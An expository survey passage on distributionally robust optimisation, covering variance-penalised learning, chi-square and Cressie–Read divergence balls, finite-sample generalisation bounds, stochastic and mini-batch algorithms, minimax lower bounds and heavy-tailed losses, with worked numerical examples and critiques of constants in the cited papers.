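Duchi and Namkoong studied how well the fitted model itself will do, which a confidence interval for the lowest achievable risk does not measure. Their work on variance-based regularisation, first posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2019, uses the same chi-square ball of radius ρ/n but treats the robust risk as the mean loss plus a penalty on the loss's standard deviation. They proved bounds that hold at a given sample size.

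### Why penalise the standard deviation

Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). That margin is the same for every model. Bennett's inequality gives a margin of √(2σ² log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/(3n), which is much smaller for a model whose loss has a small variance σ², but nobody knows σ². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the sample variance s² instead:

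true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2s² log(2/δ)/n) + 7 log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017 when s² is 0.01, and 0.052 when s² is 0.25, which is about its largest possible value.

For the bound to hold for N models at once, 2N/δ replaces 2/δ. For infinite classes a covering number takes the place of N, and the constants are larger. Minimising such a bound leads to sample variance penalisation, which picks the θ with the smallest value of

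sample mean + λ · s/√n.

Setting λ = 0 gives ERM. Let A = log(3K/δ), where K is ten times the covering number at resolution 1/n. With λ = √(18A), Maurer and Pontil showed that the chosen model's risk exceeds the lowest risk by at most

√(32σ*²A/n) + 22A/(n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here σ*² is the variance of the best model's loss. The variances of the other models don't appear, because the chosen model has an upper bound no higher than the best model's.

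A simple example has two models. The first always has loss ½, and the second has loss 0 or 1 with mean ½ + 1/(2√n). ERM picks the second, worse model if its sample mean falls below ½, which is about one standard error below its expectation and happens about 16% of the time. If the penalty adds λ = 2.5 standard errors to the sample mean, the worse model is picked only when its sample mean falls 3.5 standard errors below its expectation, which happens about 0.02% of the time. A fixed λ therefore makes an error of order 1/√n rare, but λ has to grow slowly with n for the average error to fall faster than 1/√n.

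Maurer and Pontil also simulated a choice among 500 models with random means and variances, averaging over 10,000 problems at sample sizes from 10 to 500. Variance penalisation with λ = 2.5 consistently beat ERM, though the gain was small compared with the lowest risk of about ¼.

### Why the penalised objective is often not convex

Take 100 data points and a parameter θ between 0 and 2. On 99 of the points the loss is 1 whatever θ is, and on the last it is |θ − 1|. Each loss is convex in θ. The mean, 0.99 + 0.01|θ − 1|, is lowest at θ = 1. But the standard deviation, 0.0995(1 − |θ − 1|), is highest there, because the last point then differs most from the others. With λ = 1.96 the objective is about

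1.0095 − 0.0095|θ − 1|,

which has its peak at θ = 1. The minimum is at 0 or 2, even though θ = 1 has a lower loss on one point and the same loss on the rest. The standard deviation counts an unusually low loss as a fault.

Duchi and Namkoong give another example, the loss |θ − X| with X uniform on five equally spaced values. Its standard deviation varies with θ between the outermost values and is constant beyond them. It is therefore not convex in θ, since a nonconstant convex function on the line must increase without bound in at least one direction.

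Maurer and Pontil named an efficient algorithm as perhaps the most pressing open problem for their method.

### The robust risk as a convex substitute

Duchi and Namkoong instead minimise the chi-square robust risk with radius ρ/n, using f(t) = ½(t − 1)². This objective is convex whenever the loss is, as its dual form shows. In the example with 100 points and ρ = 1.92, the last point gets zero weight in the worst case, so the robust risk is 1 for every θ from 0 to 2 and has no peak there.

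If all losses lie in a range of width M, every sample satisfies

√(2ρs²/n) − 2Mρ/n ≤ robust risk − sample mean ≤ √(2ρs²/n),

where s² now divides by n. The robust risk therefore matches the variance-penalised objective with λ = √(2ρ), up to an error of 2Mρ/n. The right-hand inequality is the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with equality when the smallest loss is at most s√(n/(2ρ)) below the mean. Since no loss is more than M below the mean, s² ≥ 2ρM²/n is enough.

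The left-hand inequality also follows from this condition. If s² is smaller than 2ρM²/n, then √(2ρs²/n) is less than 2Mρ/n, so the left side is negative, while the robust risk is never below the sample mean. In the example, s² at θ = 1 is 0.0099, below the threshold of 0.0384. The robust risk exceeds the mean by 0.01 there, compared with 0.0195 for the standard-deviation penalty.

If equality holds for every θ in a convex region, the penalised objective is also convex there. It can be nonconvex only where the nonnegativity constraint on the weights binds.

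Equality is likely once n is large relative to M²/σ². The preprint gives a probability of at least 1 − exp(−nσ²/(11M²)). Both versions state the main requirement as n ≥ 44M²/σ², but the preprint's proof uses 44ρM²/σ², so the stated requirement is missing a factor of ρ. For an error rate of 0.1 and ρ = 1.92, the corrected condition requires about 940 observations. A uniform version covers all models with variance above a threshold. For a Lipschitz loss with d parameters, that threshold is of order (ρM² + dD²L² log³ n)/n, where D is the diameter of the parameter set and L is the Lipschitz constant.

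### The main generalisation theorem

Let N be the covering number of the losses at resolution ε, on any 2n data points. Take t ≥ log 12, ρ ≥ 9t and n ≥ 8M²/t. Duchi and Namkoong proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t), every model satisfies

true risk ≤ robust risk on the sample + 11Mρ/(3n) + (2 + 4√(2t/n))ε.

With the same probability, the model θ̂ that minimises the robust risk satisfies

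true risk of θ̂ ≤ min over θ of { E_P[ℓ(θ; X)] + 2√(2ρ Var(ℓ(θ; X))/n) } + 19Mρ/(3n) + (2 + 4√(2t/n))ε.

The first bound lets a user certify a fitted model from its training objective. The second compares θ̂ with the best trade-off between risk and variance. The θ that achieves this trade-off may have slightly higher risk than the lowest possible if its loss varies less.

The reasoning resembles Maurer and Pontil's:

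- An empirical Bernstein bound controls every model's true risk by its sample mean and standard deviation.
- The left-hand inequality above replaces this penalised mean with the robust risk, at a cost of order Mρ/n.
- The robust risk of θ̂ is no higher than that of any other θ, and the right-hand inequality bounds the robust risk of that θ.
- For one fixed θ, the sample mean and standard deviation are close to their true values.

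Model complexity affects the bound through ρ. For the probability to be near 1, t must exceed log N, and ρ must be at least nine times t. For a Lipschitz loss with d parameters and ε = 1/n, log N is at most d log(1 + nDL), so ρ has to grow like d log n. With 20 parameters, M = DL = 1 and 95% confidence, n = 10,000 requires a ρ of about 1,700. The term 19Mρ/(3n) is then 1.08, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. At n = 1,000,000 the term is 0.016. The asymptotic confidence interval for the lowest risk needs only ρ = 1.92 on this scale.

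Some kernel methods have covering numbers too large for this theorem. For these, Duchi and Namkoong use localised Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses can correlate with random signs among models with a small mean squared loss. For a Gaussian kernel, a ρ of order √(log n) is enough. But this bound also multiplies the risk by 1 + 2√(2ρ/n). For a model with positive risk and zero variance, that factor alone adds an error of at least order 1/√n.

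The terms in M/n are unavoidable. Suppose a loss is M with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. About 37% of samples of size n contain no large loss. In those samples, the sample mean and variance and the robust risk are all 0, but the true risk is M/n, which is unbounded if M is.

### An error of order 1/n where ERM gets 1/√n

If the best model's loss has zero variance, the square-root term in the theorem is zero and the excess risk is at most of order ρ/n. ERM has a similar guarantee when the lowest risk is zero, because the variance of a loss in [0, M] is at most M times its mean. The robust guarantee also covers the case where the best model's loss is constant but positive.

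To show that ERM can be slower, Duchi and Namkoong estimate a median. X is 0 with probability a, and 1 or −1 with probability (1 − a)/2 each. The loss is |θ − X| − |X|, with θ between −1 and 1. The risk is a|θ|, so the best θ is 0, where the loss is 0 at every data point.

ERM chooses θ = 1 if more than half the observations are 1, and θ = −1 if more than half are −1. If a = 1/√n, the expected share of ones is about one standard error below half, so ERM chooses 1 or −1 in about 32% of samples when n is large. In those samples, its excess risk is 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

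For θ > 0, the sample mean of the loss is θ(1 − 2p), where p is the share of ones, and its standard deviation is 2θ√(p(1 − p)). The robust method therefore gives a positive θ instead of 0 only if p exceeds half by about √(2ρ) standard errors. With ρ = 1.92, it gives a nonzero θ, positive or negative, in about 0.3% of samples. With ρ = 3 log n, the value used in the paper, this almost never happens at n = 10,000.

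The theorem gives a much looser bound than this direct calculation. The paper's bound of 45 log n/n is 0.041 at n = 10,000, four times ERM's error in its bad samples. The constant 45 is also too small, because its derivation sets t = ρ while the theorem requires ρ ≥ 9t, but correcting it doesn't change the rate.

The gap also depends on changing the distribution as n grows, so that it is the hardest one at each sample size. For a fixed a, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that ERM leaves 0 by 2e^(−na²/2), which is about 4 × 10⁻²² for a = 0.1 and n = 10,000, so no single distribution in the example keeps ERM at the 1/√n rate.

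Subtracting |X| also matters because it removes all variance from the loss at θ = 0. It doesn't change the ERM solution, since |X| doesn't involve θ. With the plain loss |θ − X|, the variance at θ = 0 is a(1 − a), and the theorem gives an error of order √(log n)/n^(3/4), which shrinks faster than 1/√n but more slowly than log n/n.

### Where ERM does as well or better

Variance penalisation can also favour the wrong model. In another of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, X is B with probability (1 + a)/2 and −B otherwise, and the loss is |θ − X|. The best θ is B. Choosing 0 gives a constant loss and an excess risk of aB, while choosing −B gives an excess risk of 2aB. With a = 1/√n, ERM picks −B in about 16% of samples and B in the rest, for an average excess risk of 0.32aB. The robust method with ρ = 1.92 picks −B in only 0.15% of samples, but it picks 0 in about 83%, so its average excess risk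 is 0.83aB, more than double that of ERM.

When the loss is convex and Lipschitz and the risk grows quadratically around a unique minimiser, both robust learning and ERM have excess risk of order d log(n/d)/n, provided ρ is not much larger than d log(n/d). This result weakens the paper's comparison of the two methods for regression with absolute loss and uniform noise on [−B, B]. There, the leading term of the robust bound depends only on B, while the ERM bound also depends on the size of the parameter set. But the risk in this problem is quadratic near the optimum, so ERM also reaches the faster rate if the inputs vary in every direction. The methods' actual errors therefore need not differ in the way their upper bounds do.

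For smooth losses, the penalty shifts the solution by −√(2ρ/n) H⁻¹g and adds ρgᵀH⁻¹g/n to the average excess risk, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at the best model and g is the gradient of the loss's standard deviation there. The preprint's theorem omits H⁻¹, which follows from the first-order condition. In linear regression with a correct model and Gaussian noise, g is zero, so the robust estimate is asymptotically as good as least squares.

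Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved a much more general limit. The result covers penalties and divergence balls with a tuning parameter that shrinks to zero as n grows, in smooth problems of fixed dimension. There are three cases:

- If the parameter shrinks faster than 1/√n, the method has the same limiting excess risk as ERM.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the excess risk is of a larger order than ERM's.
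- If it shrinks exactly as 1/√n, the limit gains a positive constant and some extra noise with mean zero.

For the chi-square ball, the parameter is √(ρ/n). A fixed ρ therefore gives both the constant and the noise, while a ρ that grows like log n gives an error of order log n/n, compared with 1/n for ERM. If g is zero, the comparison is inconclusive. Ridge regression can still beat least squares on average, but Lam explains that the gain is of order 1/n², which is too small to appear in the limit. The median example doesn't contradict these results, because its loss is piecewise linear and its distribution changes with n.

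### Stochastic gradients at a cost of log n per step

Computing the exact gradient of the robust risk requires all n losses and their worst-case weights. ERM avoids passes over the full data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one random example at a time. Applying this to the dual form fails, because the variance of the gradients explodes as the multiplier λ approaches zero. Namkoong and Duchi, in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (2016), instead treat the problem as a game between the model and the weights. Each step does the following:

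1. Draw one example, with probability proportional to its current weight.
2. Move the model parameters down the gradient of that example's loss.
3. Raise that example's weight in proportion to its loss divided by its sampling probability, which makes the update correct on average.
4. Project the weights back onto the ball.

The projection changes all n weights, so doing it directly takes time proportional to n. For chi-square, Namkoong and Duchi store the weights in a balanced search tree, along with partial sums of the weights and their squares. Sampling, updating and projecting then take O(log n) time. They also keep every weight above a small minimum, since dividing by a tiny probability would make the updates too noisy.

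For a parameter set of radius R, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of (R²L² + ρ)/ε² steps, compared with R²L²/ε² for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. An accuracy of 1/√n therefore takes about n steps. But benefiting from a statistical error of order 1/n requires an equally small optimisation error, which takes about n² steps under the same bound. On a Reuters news collection with 723,969 training documents, the method quickly came within about 2% of the optimal objective, though full gradient descent eventually got closer.

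### Experiments on proteins and news articles

Duchi and Namkoong first ran a simulation in which the best model has zero loss at every data point, a setting that favours their method. The robust solution cut the average excess risk by more than a factor of five at n = 100, and to almost nothing at n = 500.

Their first real dataset has 6,590 protein fragments with 50,960 features each. The task is to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts the fragment, which it does in 1,360 cases. They trained classifiers with logistic loss on 90% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Test results were as follows, with the radius based on the training sample of 5,931:

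| ρ | Radius ρ/n | Logistic loss | All errors | Errors on cut fragments | Errors on uncut fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The robust models make fewer errors than ERM on the rare class and about as many on the common one. Overall error falls from 6.39% to 5.67%, or about five fewer errors in a test set of 659 fragments. On logistic loss, which the theorem is about, ERM is best throughout. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why classification improves while the loss gets worse.

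The second dataset has 804,414 Reuters articles in four overlapping categories. They trained on one tenth of the articles and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times. Economics is the rarest category, with 15% of articles. ERM found 67.6% of the economics articles, and the robust method with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%. Among the articles labelled as economics, the share labelled correctly fell from 89.0% with ERM to 86.6% at ρ = 100,000 and 74.8% at ρ = 1,000,000. The average logistic loss again increased with ρ.

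The largest improvements on rare classes come from balls much larger than needed to account for sampling error. In the protein data, about 21% of fragments are cut, with a standard error of half a percentage point, but a ball of radius 1.7 contains distributions in which 95% are cut.

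## Learning rates when the ball keeps a fixed size, 2018 to 2021

Balls as large as the ones that helped most on the protein data make sense only as protection against a real change in the population. The target is then the robust risk under P, with a fixed radius ρ. Duchi and Namkoong, in work on uniform performance first posted in 2018 and published in 2021, derived how fast the plug-in estimator approaches this target. For chi-square balls the error falls like 1/√n, as it does for ERM. For Cressie–Read balls with k below 2 it falls more slowly, and they proved that no other method has a faster worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

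### The upper bound

The theorem covers k > 1 and losses between 0 and M, where M is at least 1. Take a single model, chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), its plug-in robust risk differs from its true robust risk by at most

10 · n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) · c²M · max(c/(c − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2 log n)),

where c is again (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). If k is 2 or more, k* is at most 2 and the error falls like 1/√n, up to the logarithm. At k = 1.5 it falls like the cube root of 1/n, and at k = 1.25 like the fifth root.

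For a learned model the bound has to hold over the whole class. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, the parameter set has d dimensions and diameter D, and the loss of one reference model never exceeds M₀. Then, with the same probability, the robust risk of the plug-in minimiser exceeds the lowest achievable robust risk by at most

60 · n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) · c²(LD + M₀) · max(c/(c − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2d log(2n))).

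No model's loss can exceed LD + M₀, so L and D scale the whole bound, while d appears only under the square root. To keep the error constant, n must grow roughly in proportion to d when k is at least 2. For smaller k, n must grow like d^(k*/2), which is d^1.5 at k = 1.5.

The theorem establishes the exponent of the rate, but these constants are far too large for practical use. With k = 2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound for a single model reaches 0.1 only at about 20 million observations. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.1, the standard error of the plug-in estimate falls to 0.1 at about 50 observations.

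### How the proof works

By the dual form, the plug-in robust risk is the minimum over η of

η + c · (average of (ℓ − η)₊^k* over the sample)^(1/k*).

The proof first fixes the model and η. This leaves c times the k*-th root of the average of the k*-th powers of n excess losses. One data point can change this root much more than it would change an ordinary average. If all the excess losses are 0 and one rises to M, the root rises from 0 to M/n^(1/k*). For n = 10,000, that is 0.01M at k = 2 and 0.046M at k = 1.5, compared with 0.0001M for an ordinary average.

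A common concentration bound, which limits how far a function of n independent observations strays from its mean, is too loose here. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared largest effects of each observation, which gives √n · n^(−1/k*). At k = 2 this equals 1, so the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. It is loose because the observations can't all have their largest effect at the same time. Duchi and Namkoong get a better bound because the k*-th root is a convex function of the losses. For convex functions of independent bounded variables, an inequality of Michel Talagrand requires only a limit on how fast the function changes with the Euclidean distance between two lists of losses. Here that limit is n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), and the random error has the same order.

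**Bias.** Taking a root after averaging makes the result too low on average. Take again a loss that is M with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, now as the excess loss. The true value of the root is M/n^(1/k*), but the 37% of samples without a large loss give 0. Averaged over all samples, the plug-in value is 23% too low at k = 2 and 28% too low at k = 1.5. The proof shows that for bounded losses the bias never exceeds the order of this example, n^(−1/max(k*, 2)). (The lemma as printed has the square root of the range of the excess loss where the range itself belongs. The theorem is unaffected, because its constant already allows for the larger value.)

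The robust risk is a minimum over η, so both bounds must hold for every η that could be the minimiser. For losses in [0, M], the minimiser always lies between −M/(c − 1) and M. A fine grid over this interval is enough, and it adds the 2 log n under the root. The interval has length cM/(c − 1), which is the source of the factor c/(c − 1) in the theorem. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.001 this factor is about 1,000, even though the robust risk is then close to the ordinary risk. The bound goes to infinity as ρ goes to 0 even though the problem gets easier, which is a weakness of the proof.

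The bound for one model extends to all models through a finite cover. If two models' losses differ by at most ε at every data point, their expected losses differ by at most ε under every distribution, and so do their robust risks, however large the ball is. The covering number therefore has to measure distance by the largest difference over all data points. Closeness on average is not enough, because the worst-case weights may concentrate on points where the losses differ. With N models in the cover, the total failure probability is at most N times that of one model, so t has to grow by log N. For Lipschitz losses, log N is at most d log(1 + DL/ε), which puts d under the square root. The excess risk is at most twice the largest gap, by the same argument as for ERM.

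This argument requires boundedness because Talagrand's inequality, the bias bound and the interval for η all depend on M. The Lipschitz condition is used only to keep the cover finite. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex in θ, although without convexity the plug-in minimiser may be hard to compute.

### Why no method does better

An event too rare to appear in the sample can still move the robust risk. Take an event of small probability p. If the ball gives it weight w, it uses up p·w^k of the cap on the k-th moment of the weights. The remaining cases have weights near 1 and use up about 1, which leaves k(k − 1)ρ for the event. Its weight can therefore reach about (k(k − 1)ρ/p)^(1/k), and its new probability is about

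(k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1/k*).

Let ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.0001. The exact worst-case probability is about 0.010 at k = 2, roughly 100 times p, and about 0.026 at k = 1.5, roughly 260 times p.

Duchi and Namkoong turn this into a lower bound with Le Cam's two-point method, which uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart from a sample but have different correct answers. The loss is always 0 under P₁, while under P₂ it is M with probability 1/(4n) and 0 otherwise. For n = 2,500 the large loss has probability 0.0001, and 78% of samples from P₂ don't contain it. Those samples are identical to samples from P₁, so any estimator must give the same answer for both. The correct answer is 0 under P₁ and, at k = 1.5, 0.026M under P₂, so any single answer is off by at least 0.013M under one of them. For general n the gap is of order M/n^(1/k*), which matches the upper bound when k is below 2.

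Estimating the robust risk of one model might be harder than finding a good model, so the paper gives a separate lower bound for learning. It uses the loss θX with a single parameter θ between −M and M. To illustrate, θ can be seen as the size of a bet. Under P₁, the bet always gains 0.01 per unit, so the best choice is θ = M. Under P₂, it loses 1 per unit with probability 0.0001 and otherwise gains 0.01. The ordinary expected loss, which ERM aims to minimize, is still negative under P₂, so minimizing it still gives the largest bet. But with k = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the worst-case expected loss is 0.016 per unit, and the best robust choice is not to bet. After 2,500 gains and no losses, a learner can't tell whether the data came from P₁ or P₂. Betting M gives an excess robust risk of 0.016M under P₂, and betting nothing gives 0.01M under P₁. The loss is linear, bounded and Lipschitz in one dimension,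 so model complexity doesn't cause the slow rate.

For k above 2, common events determine the rate. The paper compares two distributions, one where the probability of a loss of M is slightly above the threshold at which the adversary can move all probability onto that loss, and one where it is slightly below. Achieving an error of ε requires telling them apart, which takes about 1/ε² observations, so the rate is the usual 1/√n.

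The hardest distribution changes with n, because the rare event must be just too rare to show up in n samples. For a fixed distribution, the same paper proves a central limit theorem with errors of order 1/√n, under moment and smoothness conditions.

### Sample sizes for an error of 0.01

Setting n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) equal to 0.01 gives a rough sample size, with M = 1 and all constants and logarithms left out. A direct calculation takes the radius into account. It looks for the n at which an event of probability 1/n has a worst-case probability of 0.01. At that sample size the event is missing from about 37% of samples, and the plug-in estimate is then too low by 0.01. For ρ = 0.5:

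| k | Rate | n from the rate alone | n from the missing event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 | 152,000 |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 10 billion | 8.1 million |

The two columns differ so much at k = 1.25 because the rate omits a factor of about (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/(k − 1)), which is less than 0.001 at that k. Even so, with a slower rate, the required n grows faster as the target error shrinks. Halving the target error multiplies n by about 4 at k = 2 and, once the target is small compared with ρ, by about 8 at k = 1.5 and 32 at k = 1.25.

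At k = 3, the worst-case probability is harder to estimate for a common event than for a rare one. For an event of probability 0.3, n must reach about 5,500 before a sampling error of one standard deviation changes the worst-case probability by less than 0.01.

### What the paper left open

Duchi and Namkoong note that their upper and lower bounds match in n but not in the dimension d. The upper bound grows like √d, while the lower bound comes from a one-parameter problem. Their finite-sample guarantee covers only bounded losses, and they suggest extending it to losses with sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential tails. The guarantee is also limited to the Cressie–Read family, although the lower bounds apply to any f that grows no faster than a multiple of t^k. They would like to replace covering numbers with Rademacher complexity, which can be much smaller for rich classes.

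Later work has answered some of the questions on this list. One approach avoids bounding the gap for all models at once, and another analyzes classification error exactly but does not cover general losses.

### Small batches and bounds without the dimension

At each step, Levy and colleagues draw a small batch of n points instead of using all N training losses. They compute the worst-case weights within the batch and update the model with the weighted gradient. On average, this method minimises the expected robust risk of a batch, which is lower than the true robust risk.

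For losses between 0 and M, they bounded the difference, up to constant factors, by

- M/√(αn) for CVaR at level α, and never more than M,
- M√((1 + ρ) log n/n) for a chi-square ball of radius ρ,
- M²/(λn) for a chi-square penalty, which drops the ball and subtracts λ times the divergence from the adversary's expected loss.

For CVaR, consider a classifier that errs with probability 0.01, and set α = 0.01. The worst 1% of cases are then all errors, so the true CVaR is 1. The CVaR of a batch of 100 is 1 if the batch contains an error, which happens with probability 0.63, and 0 otherwise, so the bias is 0.37. With a batch of 10,000 the bias is about 0.04. This reduction is close to the factor of 10 that the 1/√n bound predicts. Losses with two values are the worst case in general. If the quantile function of the loss is Lipschitz, the bias falls like 1/n for every ball or penalty of this type.

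These bias bounds hold separately at each θ, so they need no covering argument or union bound. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant L on a set of diameter D, ordinary stochastic gradient descent minimises the expected batch risk to accuracy ε in about (LD/ε)² steps, and a large enough batch keeps the bias below ε. For the chi-square ball, the total is about (1 + ρ)/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, with L, D and M set to 1 and logarithms omitted.

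The cost per step can be much lower with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique for simulating the effect of a large batch with few draws:

1. Compute the gradient on a small batch.
2. Pick a larger batch size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the one before.
3. On the larger batch, compute the gradient minus the average of the gradients on its two halves.
4. Divide this correction by the probability of having picked that size, and add it to the small-batch gradient.

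The corrections cancel the bias, so the result has the same expectation as the gradient on the largest batch. Starting from a batch of 10, matching the expected gradient of a batch of 10,240 takes 110 draws on average. The method works for CVaR and the chi-square penalty because the corrections shrink quickly as batches grow. They may not shrink quickly for the chi-square ball, so Levy and colleagues rewrite the ball as a penalty plus λρ, split the possible values of λ into intervals whose upper end is twice their lower end, and minimise over θ and λ on each interval.

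The resulting numbers of gradient evaluations, again without L, D, M and logarithms, are:

| Objective | Full gradient descent | Levy and colleagues | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | N/ε² | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| Chi-square penalty λ | N/ε² | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| Chi-square ball of radius ρ | N/ε² | ρ/ε³ | ρ/ε² |

The factor 1/α is unavoidable because only about a fraction α of the draws carry information about the tail. For the chi-square ball, a gap of 1/ε remained open in 2020.

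The results also hold when every draw is a fresh observation from P. The number of evaluations is then the sample size, and the guarantee applies to the true robust risk. This sample size does not depend explicitly on d, whereas the covering argument gives about ρ²d/ε² for chi-square. At ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are equal at about d = 100, ignoring constants, and the covering bound is better for smaller d. The first bound can still depend on dimension through D. If each of d parameters ranges from 0 to 1, then D = √d, so the factor D² equals d.

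### The batch methods in practice

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks. One dataset combined 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To come within 2% of the optimal robust objective, full gradient descent needed 27 to 36 times as much work as training on batches of 50 to 5,000 examples on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. For the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, training with batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes, while full gradient descent took 380 minutes.

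Small batches biased the solution less than the theory predicted. This bias was small at batch sizes just above 10 in nearly every case, except for the chi-square ball on the digits. The bias in the objective was as large as predicted, but the batch objective and the true objective had similar minimisers. The multilevel method performed worse than small batches despite its better guarantee. Its gradients were so noisy that, for the chi-square penalty, it never came within 2% of the optimum on either dataset.

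On the digits, the robust models reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with almost no increase in average loss. On ImageNet, the log loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10%, and accuracy on those classes rose by about 4 points, but average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

### A sharper answer for classification error

The covering argument can fail completely when the loss is 1 on an error and 0 otherwise, because two classifiers that disagree on even one point have losses that differ by 1 there. For example, classifiers that split the real line at a threshold have a single parameter, but no finite set of thresholds covers all the others to within ½. Learning theory measures such classes by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds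 with a fixed direction.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, settled how the required sample size depends on the VC dimension d for every fixed k > 1, up to logarithms. To come within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class, a learner needs about

d · max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k − 1))/ε^max(k*, 2))

observations, plus a similar term for the confidence level. At k = 1.5 this is d · max(1/ε², ρ²/ε³). The sample size is proportional to d, whereas the covering bound for Lipschitz losses gives d^1.5. As ρ goes to 0 the formula returns to the ordinary d/ε², which repairs the divergence caused by the factor c/(c − 1).

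The proof treats the worst-case error rate q as a function of the ordinary error rate p. Since q never decreases as p grows, a classifier with the fewest errors on the sample also minimises the plug-in robust risk, and ERM attains the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. But the classifier's error rate has to be known more precisely than in ordinary learning, because q is very steep near p = 0. Its slope is of order 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k), and is about 51 when k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.0001.

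For a class of VC dimension d, the sampling error in p is of order √(pd/n) + d/n, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by the slope gives a robust error proportional to p^(1/2 − 1/k) for all but the smallest p. If k is above 2, the robust error is largest for common errors and is of order √(d/n). If k is below 2, rare errors are harder to handle than common ones, because the robust error grows as p falls, reaching order (d/n)^(1/k*) when p reaches d/n.

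Robustness increases the required sample size more when the class contains a classifier with no errors. Ordinary learning then needs about d/ε observations, but the robust version needs d · max(1/ε, ρ^(1/(k − 1))/ε^k*). With d = 10, ε = 0.01, k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants, the number of observations rises from 1,000 to 50,000. It rises because the learned classifier may still make errors too rare to appear in the sample, and the adversary gives those errors more weight.

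Covering numbers have been less fully replaced for more general bounded losses. Aigner-Horev and colleagues report that Zhou and Liu obtained a bound with Rademacher complexity in 2026, but that it has a term of order n^(−1/(2k*)). At k = 2 this term is n^(−1/4), while the covering argument gives n^(−1/2) where it applies. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* also bounds the average gap between held-out and training robust risk without covering numbers, using instead how much a model's predictions reveal about which points it was trained on.

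## Unbounded and heavy-tailed losses: what moment and smoothness conditions buy, 2018 to 2026

The finite-sample guarantees for a ball of fixed size assume that no loss exceeds some number M. Squared error with Gaussian noise violates this assumption, as do insurance claims and waiting times. The robust risk for such losses may be infinite, so a rate is meaningful only after the risk is shown to be finite.

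### When the robust risk is finite

For a Cressie–Read ball, setting η = 0 in the dual form shows that the robust risk of a non-negative loss is at most c times the k*-th root of the loss's k*-th moment. If that moment is infinite, the k*-th moment of the loss's excess over η is also infinite for every η, so the robust risk is infinite at every positive radius.

For KL, the robust risk is finite if the average of exp(ℓ/λ) in the dual form is finite for at least one λ. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 meets this condition for every λ above 1, and a KL ball of radius 0.5 raises its mean to about 2.36. A log-normal loss has finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment, so its robust risk is finite for every k above 1 but infinite for KL.

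### A Pareto loss

A Pareto loss exceeds t with probability t^(−a) for every t above 1, and its m-th moment is finite only if m is below a. The robust risk is therefore finite only if k* < a, which means k > a/(a − 1). For a = 2.5 the ordinary mean is 1.67, and a ball with ρ = 0.5 gives:

| k | k* | Robust risk | Lowest tail exponent in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | 3.16 | 1.25 |
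| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 0.83 |
| 1 (KL) | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The last column is a/k*. According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025), the ball contains distributions with tail exponents arbitrarily close to this value. A distribution with an exponent below 1 has an infinite mean.

The adversary does this by adding probability to the losses above some large t. Their ordinary probability is t^(−a), and by the earlier calculation for rare events, the adversary can raise it to about (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · t^(−a/k*) within the ball. These losses then contribute at least t times the raised probability to the mean. At k = 1.5 this product is 0.52 · t^(1/6). It is 5.2 when t is a million, even though losses above t then have an ordinary probability of only 10^(−15), and 52 when t is a trillion.

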